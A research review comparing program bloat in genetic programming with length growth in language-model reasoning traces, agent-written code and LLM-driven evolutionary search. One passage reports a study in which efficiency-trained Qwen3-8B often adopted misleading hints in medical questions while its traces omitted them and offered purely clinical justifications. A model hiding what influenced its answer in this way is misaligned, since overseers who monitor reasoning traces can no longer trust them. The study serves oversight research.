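### What a reader can still learn from a shorter trace

People originally simplified programs partly to make them easier to understand. Exact simplification doesn't change what a program computes, so someone who understands the short version knows what the long one does. But a shortened reasoning trace may be harder to follow and may leave out what actually led to the answer.

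Xia and colleagues argue that compressed traces remain interpretable because a model can expand them. In their example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct turned a string of disconnected words and arithmetic about three people's ages back into full sentences. But the expanded version also contained equations, such as M = D − 5, that were in neither the compressed trace nor the original. The model had written a plausible solution to the problem, which may not be the one the first model followed.

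Tang and colleagues had a language model compare their trillion-parameter model's traces with those of four other models on 90 AIME problems. It usually rated their model's traces easier to follow, even though these used less than half as many tokens on the problems that all five models solved. The models differ in many ways besides trimming, so the comparison doesn't show how trimming affected readability.

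The most careful evidence comes from models that learned to be brief through reinforcement learning, not from trimmed traces. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three reasoning models with ThinkPrune, L1 and Kimi k1.5's length reward. They then asked other models to predict how each one would answer a question, given its answer to a similar question. The predictors tried this both with and without seeing the reasoning trace for the first question. If a is the share of correct predictions, the usefulness of the trace is

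(a with trace − a without trace) / (1 − a without trace)

If the trace raises correct predictions from 70% to 80%, for example, it scores 33%, because it removes a third of the errors.

The score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. Training Olmo3-7B with L1 shortened its traces by about 70% and reduced its score from 38.4% to around 21%. The main reason for the lower scores was inconsistency rather than missing information. The trained models often gave different answers when asked the same question again, and no trace can help a reader predict an answer that varies at random. Across the settings, the change in score had a correlation of 0.87 with the change in consistency but only 0.46 with the change in length. Kimi k1.5's reward cut Qwen3-8B's traces by 65%, but the model's score rose slightly.

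Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether a reader could tell from the trace when something improper had influenced an answer. When the prompt revealed what the user wanted to hear, even traces 70% shorter than the original usually mentioned it. Misleading hints in medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular answer, were harder to detect after heavy compression. With L1's smallest budget, Qwen3-8B appeared to ignore the hint in 40% of the traces where it gave the hinted answer, up from 6% before training. In some of these traces, it justified the hinted answer on purely clinical grounds.

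## Where does the analogy break down?

Reasoning traces have no rules for what can be safely deleted, which is one of the ways model responses differ from evolved programs. Each difference prevents a particular inference from one field to the other, though some matter less in practice than they seem to in principle.

### A response has no offspring

Unlike an evolved program, a language model's response has no children to inherit its padding, so we can't infer that padding spreads among responses because it protects them.

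Even among programs, whether extra code protects against mutation depends on how the programs are copied. *The Struggle for Existence* (2023) describes a simulation in which a short program dominated the population at first. After 20,000 generations, longer versions that executed identical code displaced it. In that run, mutation could strike each program only once, so it could land on a surplus instruction instead of a needed one. When every instruction had its own chance of mutating, the longer programs lost their advantage. Random errors in a model's sampling resemble the second case because each token has its own chance of error.

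A form of genetic programming without copying is a closer comparison. In *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming*, Ratle and Sebag replace the stored population with a grammar that has a weight for each rule. One rule might turn an expression into a variable, and another might turn it into an operation on two other expressions. In each generation, the algorithm builds 500 new programs by choosing rules at random in proportion to their weights. It then multiplies a rule's weight by 1.001 for each of the two best programs that use the rule, and divides it by 1.001 for each of the two worst. The weights determine when an expression ends, much as a policy determines when a response ends.

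The task was to recover the law describing how a spring and damper respond to a force. In standard genetic programming, the average program shrank for a few generations and later grew exponentially until the end of the run. With the grammar method, average program size stayed almost constant. The better of its two versions found the exact law in 5 of 20 runs.

Programs could have grown under the grammar method too. If an expression splits into two with probability q and otherwise ends, the average program has (1 − q)/(1 − 2q) leaves when there is no depth limit. That is 3 leaves when q is 0.4 and 25.5 when it is 0.49, so a small drift in the weights could have made programs much larger. A likely reason they didn't grow is that useless rules appear in good and bad programs alike, so the increases and decreases in their weights cancel.

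This result comes from one problem and a system that limited the depth of its trees, but it suggests that selection among programs of variable length isn't enough to cause bloat, and that copying matters. If so, bloat in standard genetic programming gives little reason to expect a policy's responses to lengthen. When they do, the cause may be something evolved populations lack, such as the shared weights through which training on hard questions lengthens answers to easy ones.

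### Every token gives the model more to work with

Even meaningless filler can sometimes raise a model's accuracy, so we can't assume that a reasoning step is as safe to remove as an intron just because its content is meaningless.

In ordinary reasoning traces, though, this benefit seems to be small. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compares concise and wordy traces that follow the same reasoning plan. On MATH-500, the wordier traces changed reasoning models' accuracy by about −0.5 percentage points (interval −1.0 to 0). When the plan was not held fixed, trace length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.25 for one of the models, Qwen3-4B. That correlation largely disappeared once the plan was fixed, because the model's long traces tended to be its harder and more error-prone attempts.

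Wordiness did improve accuracy in some models without reasoning training. On grade-school problems, Mistral-7B gained about eight points, and a small Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode off gained nearly five. On MATH-500, wordiness made almost no difference to these kinds of models. The objection is therefore correct in principle, but for reasoning models, extra wording within a fixed plan affects accuracy about as little as inactive code affects a program's output.

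### Training starts from existing habits

Genetic programming usually starts from small random programs, whereas reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model whose typical output length was shaped by its training text, and perhaps by instruction tuning. Vanneschi and colleagues assume that there is no bloat at the start, but this assumption fails if the model's outputs are already needlessly long before reinforcement learning.

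*GRPO-VPS* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three models trained on the same 7,500 competition problems, using GRPO with a verifiable reward and eight rollouts per question. The results are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Tokens before | Tokens after GRPO | Accuracy before | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 391 | 3,115 | 6.9% | 11.1% |
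| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 5,237 | 3,772 | 15.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4,736 | 3,620 | 21.3% | 51.2% |

During training, Gemma's responses became eight times as long, while the Qwen models' responses shrank by about a quarter. The smaller Qwen model initially wrote about 4,850 more tokens per response than Gemma, but the gap was under 700 tokens after training.

For the smaller Qwen model, the ratio of growth to error reduction is about −0.9. A negative ratio means only that the model writes less than it did at the start, and its responses can still be bloated. The same team's method, GRPO-VPS, produced responses 11% shorter than plain GRPO's and raised accuracy to 43.6%, so plain GRPO had left some excess.

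Wang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the starting models. In their account, instruction tuning had led Gemma to answer briefly, and its longer attempts were more often right, so training reinforced them. The Qwen models started out writing redundant, repetitive text and learned to compress it. This explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in family, size and prompt format, and the paper doesn't report the lengths of right and wrong answers separately.

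The token counts also need some caution, because most of the averages exceed the paper's stated limit of 3,072 tokens for both training and testing. Either the limit or the counts must differ from the description. After training, Gemma averaged close to 3,000 tokens on all four benchmarks, although one is much easier than the others. Many of its responses may have failed to stop, in which case only part of the added length was reasoning.

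### Does any theory of bloat predict both trends?

The theories of bloat were built to explain growth, and none of them predicts that the Qwen models' responses should shrink. Removal bias and crossover bias don't apply because reinforcement learning has no crossover. Protection and the greater number of possible long outputs would both favour longer responses from any starting point.

A supporter of these theories could answer that bloat happens after improvement stops, and that the Qwen models were still improving. In Ratle and Sebag's standard runs, average size also fell at first, before its long rise. Testing this reply would require training a model like Qwen2.5-Math long after its accuracy levelled off, to see whether its responses began to grow.

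Hitchhiking is easier to test because it depends on every part of a response receiving the same credit, and GRPO-VPS partly removes that condition. The method divides each response into segments and measures how likely the model is to give the correct answer after each one. It then adds 1.2 times the change in that probability to the segment's advantage. A segment that doesn't change the probability gets no such addition, but it still shares in the credit for the final result.

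With this method, Gemma's responses averaged 2,399 tokens instead of 3,115, and its accuracy of 11.7% was slightly higher than with plain GRPO. About a quarter of the growth was therefore unnecessary, which is consistent with hitchhiking. These results can't show whether the remaining growth was useful or was idle text that still received a share of the overall credit.

The covariance account is consistent with both trends and with Wang, Zhu and colleagues' explanation of the growth in Gemma's output length. But it yields a prediction only after someone measures the lengths of right and wrong answers.

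### Replies in defence of the comparison

One reply is that the argument from numbers never depended on crossover or offspring. *The Evolution of Size and Shape* states it for any search technique with a variable-length representation. The assumption that the share of programs with a given function becomes constant with length can also be relaxed. *GP Theory and its Applications*, a chapter of the *Field Guide*, reports that this holds for many languages without loops. In a simple machine language with loops, the chance that a program of length L halts falls in proportion to 1/√L, but the number of possible programs grows exponentially, so long halting programs still far outnumber short ones.

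The argument that candidates grow because long ones outnumber short ones assumes an unbiased search, but a pretrained policy is heavily biased towards some lengths. Ratle and Sebag's method also searched programs of variable length and selected for fitness, yet average size barely changed. Langdon and his co-authors themselves found new genetic operators that caused considerably less bloat. The way a search generates candidates can therefore outweigh the greater number of long ones.

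Another reply is that selection causes bloat, and reinforcement learning also involves selection. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* treats bloat as a problem even in a search that keeps one program and changes it only by mutation, so the idea of bloat does not depend on a population or crossover. According to Banzhaf and Bakurov, Tackett found that average growth was proportional to selection pressure. The covariance model of training gives a similar result.

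This reply succeeds, but an account general enough to cover Gemma, Qwen and evolved trees predicts only that length changes when it is associated with reward. It doesn't predict that useless length will be associated with reward, which is what the theories of bloat were meant to explain. For language models, that association still needs its own evidence.

### Agents that extend their own code

Some of these differences disappear when a language model writes programs and then revises them. The code persists from one revision to the next, as it does in genetic programming, and parts of it can be inactive when it runs.

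*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents 36 problems divided into 196 stages. An agent builds a small program to a specification, then has to extend its own code as new requirements arrive. Each stage starts a fresh conversation, so only the code carries over. It measures verbosity as the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, so a program that grows to meet new requirements doesn't automatically become more verbose.

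Across 15 models, verbosity rose in 75.5% of the sequences of stages. Most of the increase came from duplication, which grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns hardly changed. In one sequence, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. It handled seven command-line options with seven near-identical pairs of branches instead of writing one shared helper.

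The agents' code was on average 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects, and its verbosity rose about seven times as fast per step. The comparison of growth rates is less reliable because the steps differ. Each stage of the agents' work adds a whole feature, while the interval between two sampled versions of a human project could contain a small fix or many months of work.

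The usual theories of bloat don't explain this rise in verbosity, even though it looks like bloat. The agents never saw the hidden tests or their scores, and no rival versions of the program competed from stage to stage. Unlike the bloat in Tackett's experiments, verbosity rose with almost no selection, apart from whatever an agent tried and rejected while working. The rise probably comes from how the model edits code. Symmetric crossover removes as much code as it adds on average, but a model asked for a new feature can copy an old branch and leave the original in place.

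Orlanski and colleagues also tried a prompt that lists wasteful habits to avoid. It lowered verbosity by 28% to 36% in three models, but verbosity generally kept rising from the lower level, except in GPT 5.4, whose code improved from start to finish. Part of the initial gain may come from the prompt listing some of the same patterns that the measure counts. *Beyond Passing Tests*, the October 2026 review of code quality, found that instructions to write good code increased maintainability issues in every model it tested with a single call. It also found that maintainability improved with capability across thirteen newer models, so the levels in *SlopCodeBench* may already be out of date.

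### Does verbose reasoning lead to verbose code?

If a single habit of wordiness caused both long reasoning and long code, training that lengthens reasoning might also lengthen code. *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies on improving model-written code, reports no known direct measurement of this link. Models' code isn't always wordy, either. In one comparison cited in the review, it was shorter than the reference solutions, though more complicated.

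Reasoning traces can also contain drafts of the code, which makes a simple correlation between trace length and code length hard to interpret. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) examines a trace in which Qwen3-32B used 1,541 tokens to draft code and another 1,496 to choose a method. A model that writes long code will produce longer traces whenever it drafts the code first, even if the rest of its reasoning is brief. Long traces can also leave less room for code. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) describes traces that use up the output limit before the model has written any usable code.

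A cleaner test would train copies of one model to reason at different lengths, then compare the code they write for problems that all the copies solve. If the copies with longer traces wrote more redundant code, then training a model to reason at greater length would also have made its code more redundant.

### Evolutionary search with a language model

The two fields overlap most in searches where a language model proposes changes to programs and a fitness score determines which survive. LLaMEA, for example, uses a model to write and revise optimisation algorithms. *Code Evolution Graphs* (2025) reports that the number of tokens in LLaMEA's programs rises consistently, especially with GPT-4o.

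The prompt can affect whether programs grow. Van Stein, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Space Analysis of LLM-driven Meta-heuristic Discovery*, compared six versions of LLaMEA, all using OpenAI's o4-mini, and ran each five times with a budget of 100 programs. When the prompt always asked the model to refine and simplify a program, code length stayed fairly stable or fell. The best-performing version mixed that prompt with requests for a new algorithm, and replaced its current program only when it found a better one. Its programs improved steadily without bloating, while those from other versions often grew without a proportional gain in performance. Keeping only the best program probably doesn't prevent growth by itself, since *Code Evolution Graphs* found growth under the same kind of selection.

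*LLM-Meta-SR* provides the most direct test because it compares runs with and without bloat controls. The controls are a prompt instruction to write at most 30 lines and a survival rule based on both fitness and length. The table shows medians for the best programs from runs that differed mainly in these controls.

| Model and prompt | Lines, with controls | Lines, without | Score, with controls | Score, without |
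|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, expert advice in prompt | 43 | 80 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 Mini, expert advice in prompt | 50 | 124 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no expert advice | 36 | 211 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Each figure comes from only three runs, and program lengths varied widely without the controls. But removing more than half of GPT-5 Mini's code did not lower its score, so the excess meets the working test for bloat. Programs exceeded the requested 30 lines even with the controls, which is why the system also needed to select for shorter programs.

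Growth is sometimes much smaller. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs from four systems. On mathematical tasks, the best program was a median of 1.33 times as long as the starting program. On programming-contest tasks, which began with large programs, length hardly changed. About 30% of the lines added during the runs exactly restored lines that the search had deleted earlier, which means that much of the editing replaced old code without building on it.

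These figures could miss bloat elsewhere in the population, because they follow only the best program found so far. In Ratle and Sebag's standard runs, the best program became very small while the average program grew much larger. The figures could also miss bloat late in a run, because bloat usually sets in when the search stops improving, and the best program stops changing at that point. On the mathematical tasks, the typical run found its best program about three quarters of the way through.

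The design of the archive may also restrain growth. OpenEvolve, one of the four systems, sorts programs into cells by length and by how much their code differs. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) explains that a new program has to beat only the current occupant of its own cell. This protects short programs without penalising long ones, because a long program that scores slightly better can't displace a much shorter one, although it could in an ordinary tournament.

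None of these comparisons separates the effect of selection from the model's own tendency to add code. Tackett's control would separate them by running the same search with parents chosen at random. If the programs stopped growing, selection would be the cause, as in genetic programming. If they kept growing, the cause would be the way the model edits, which *SlopCodeBench* suggests can add redundant code even without selection.
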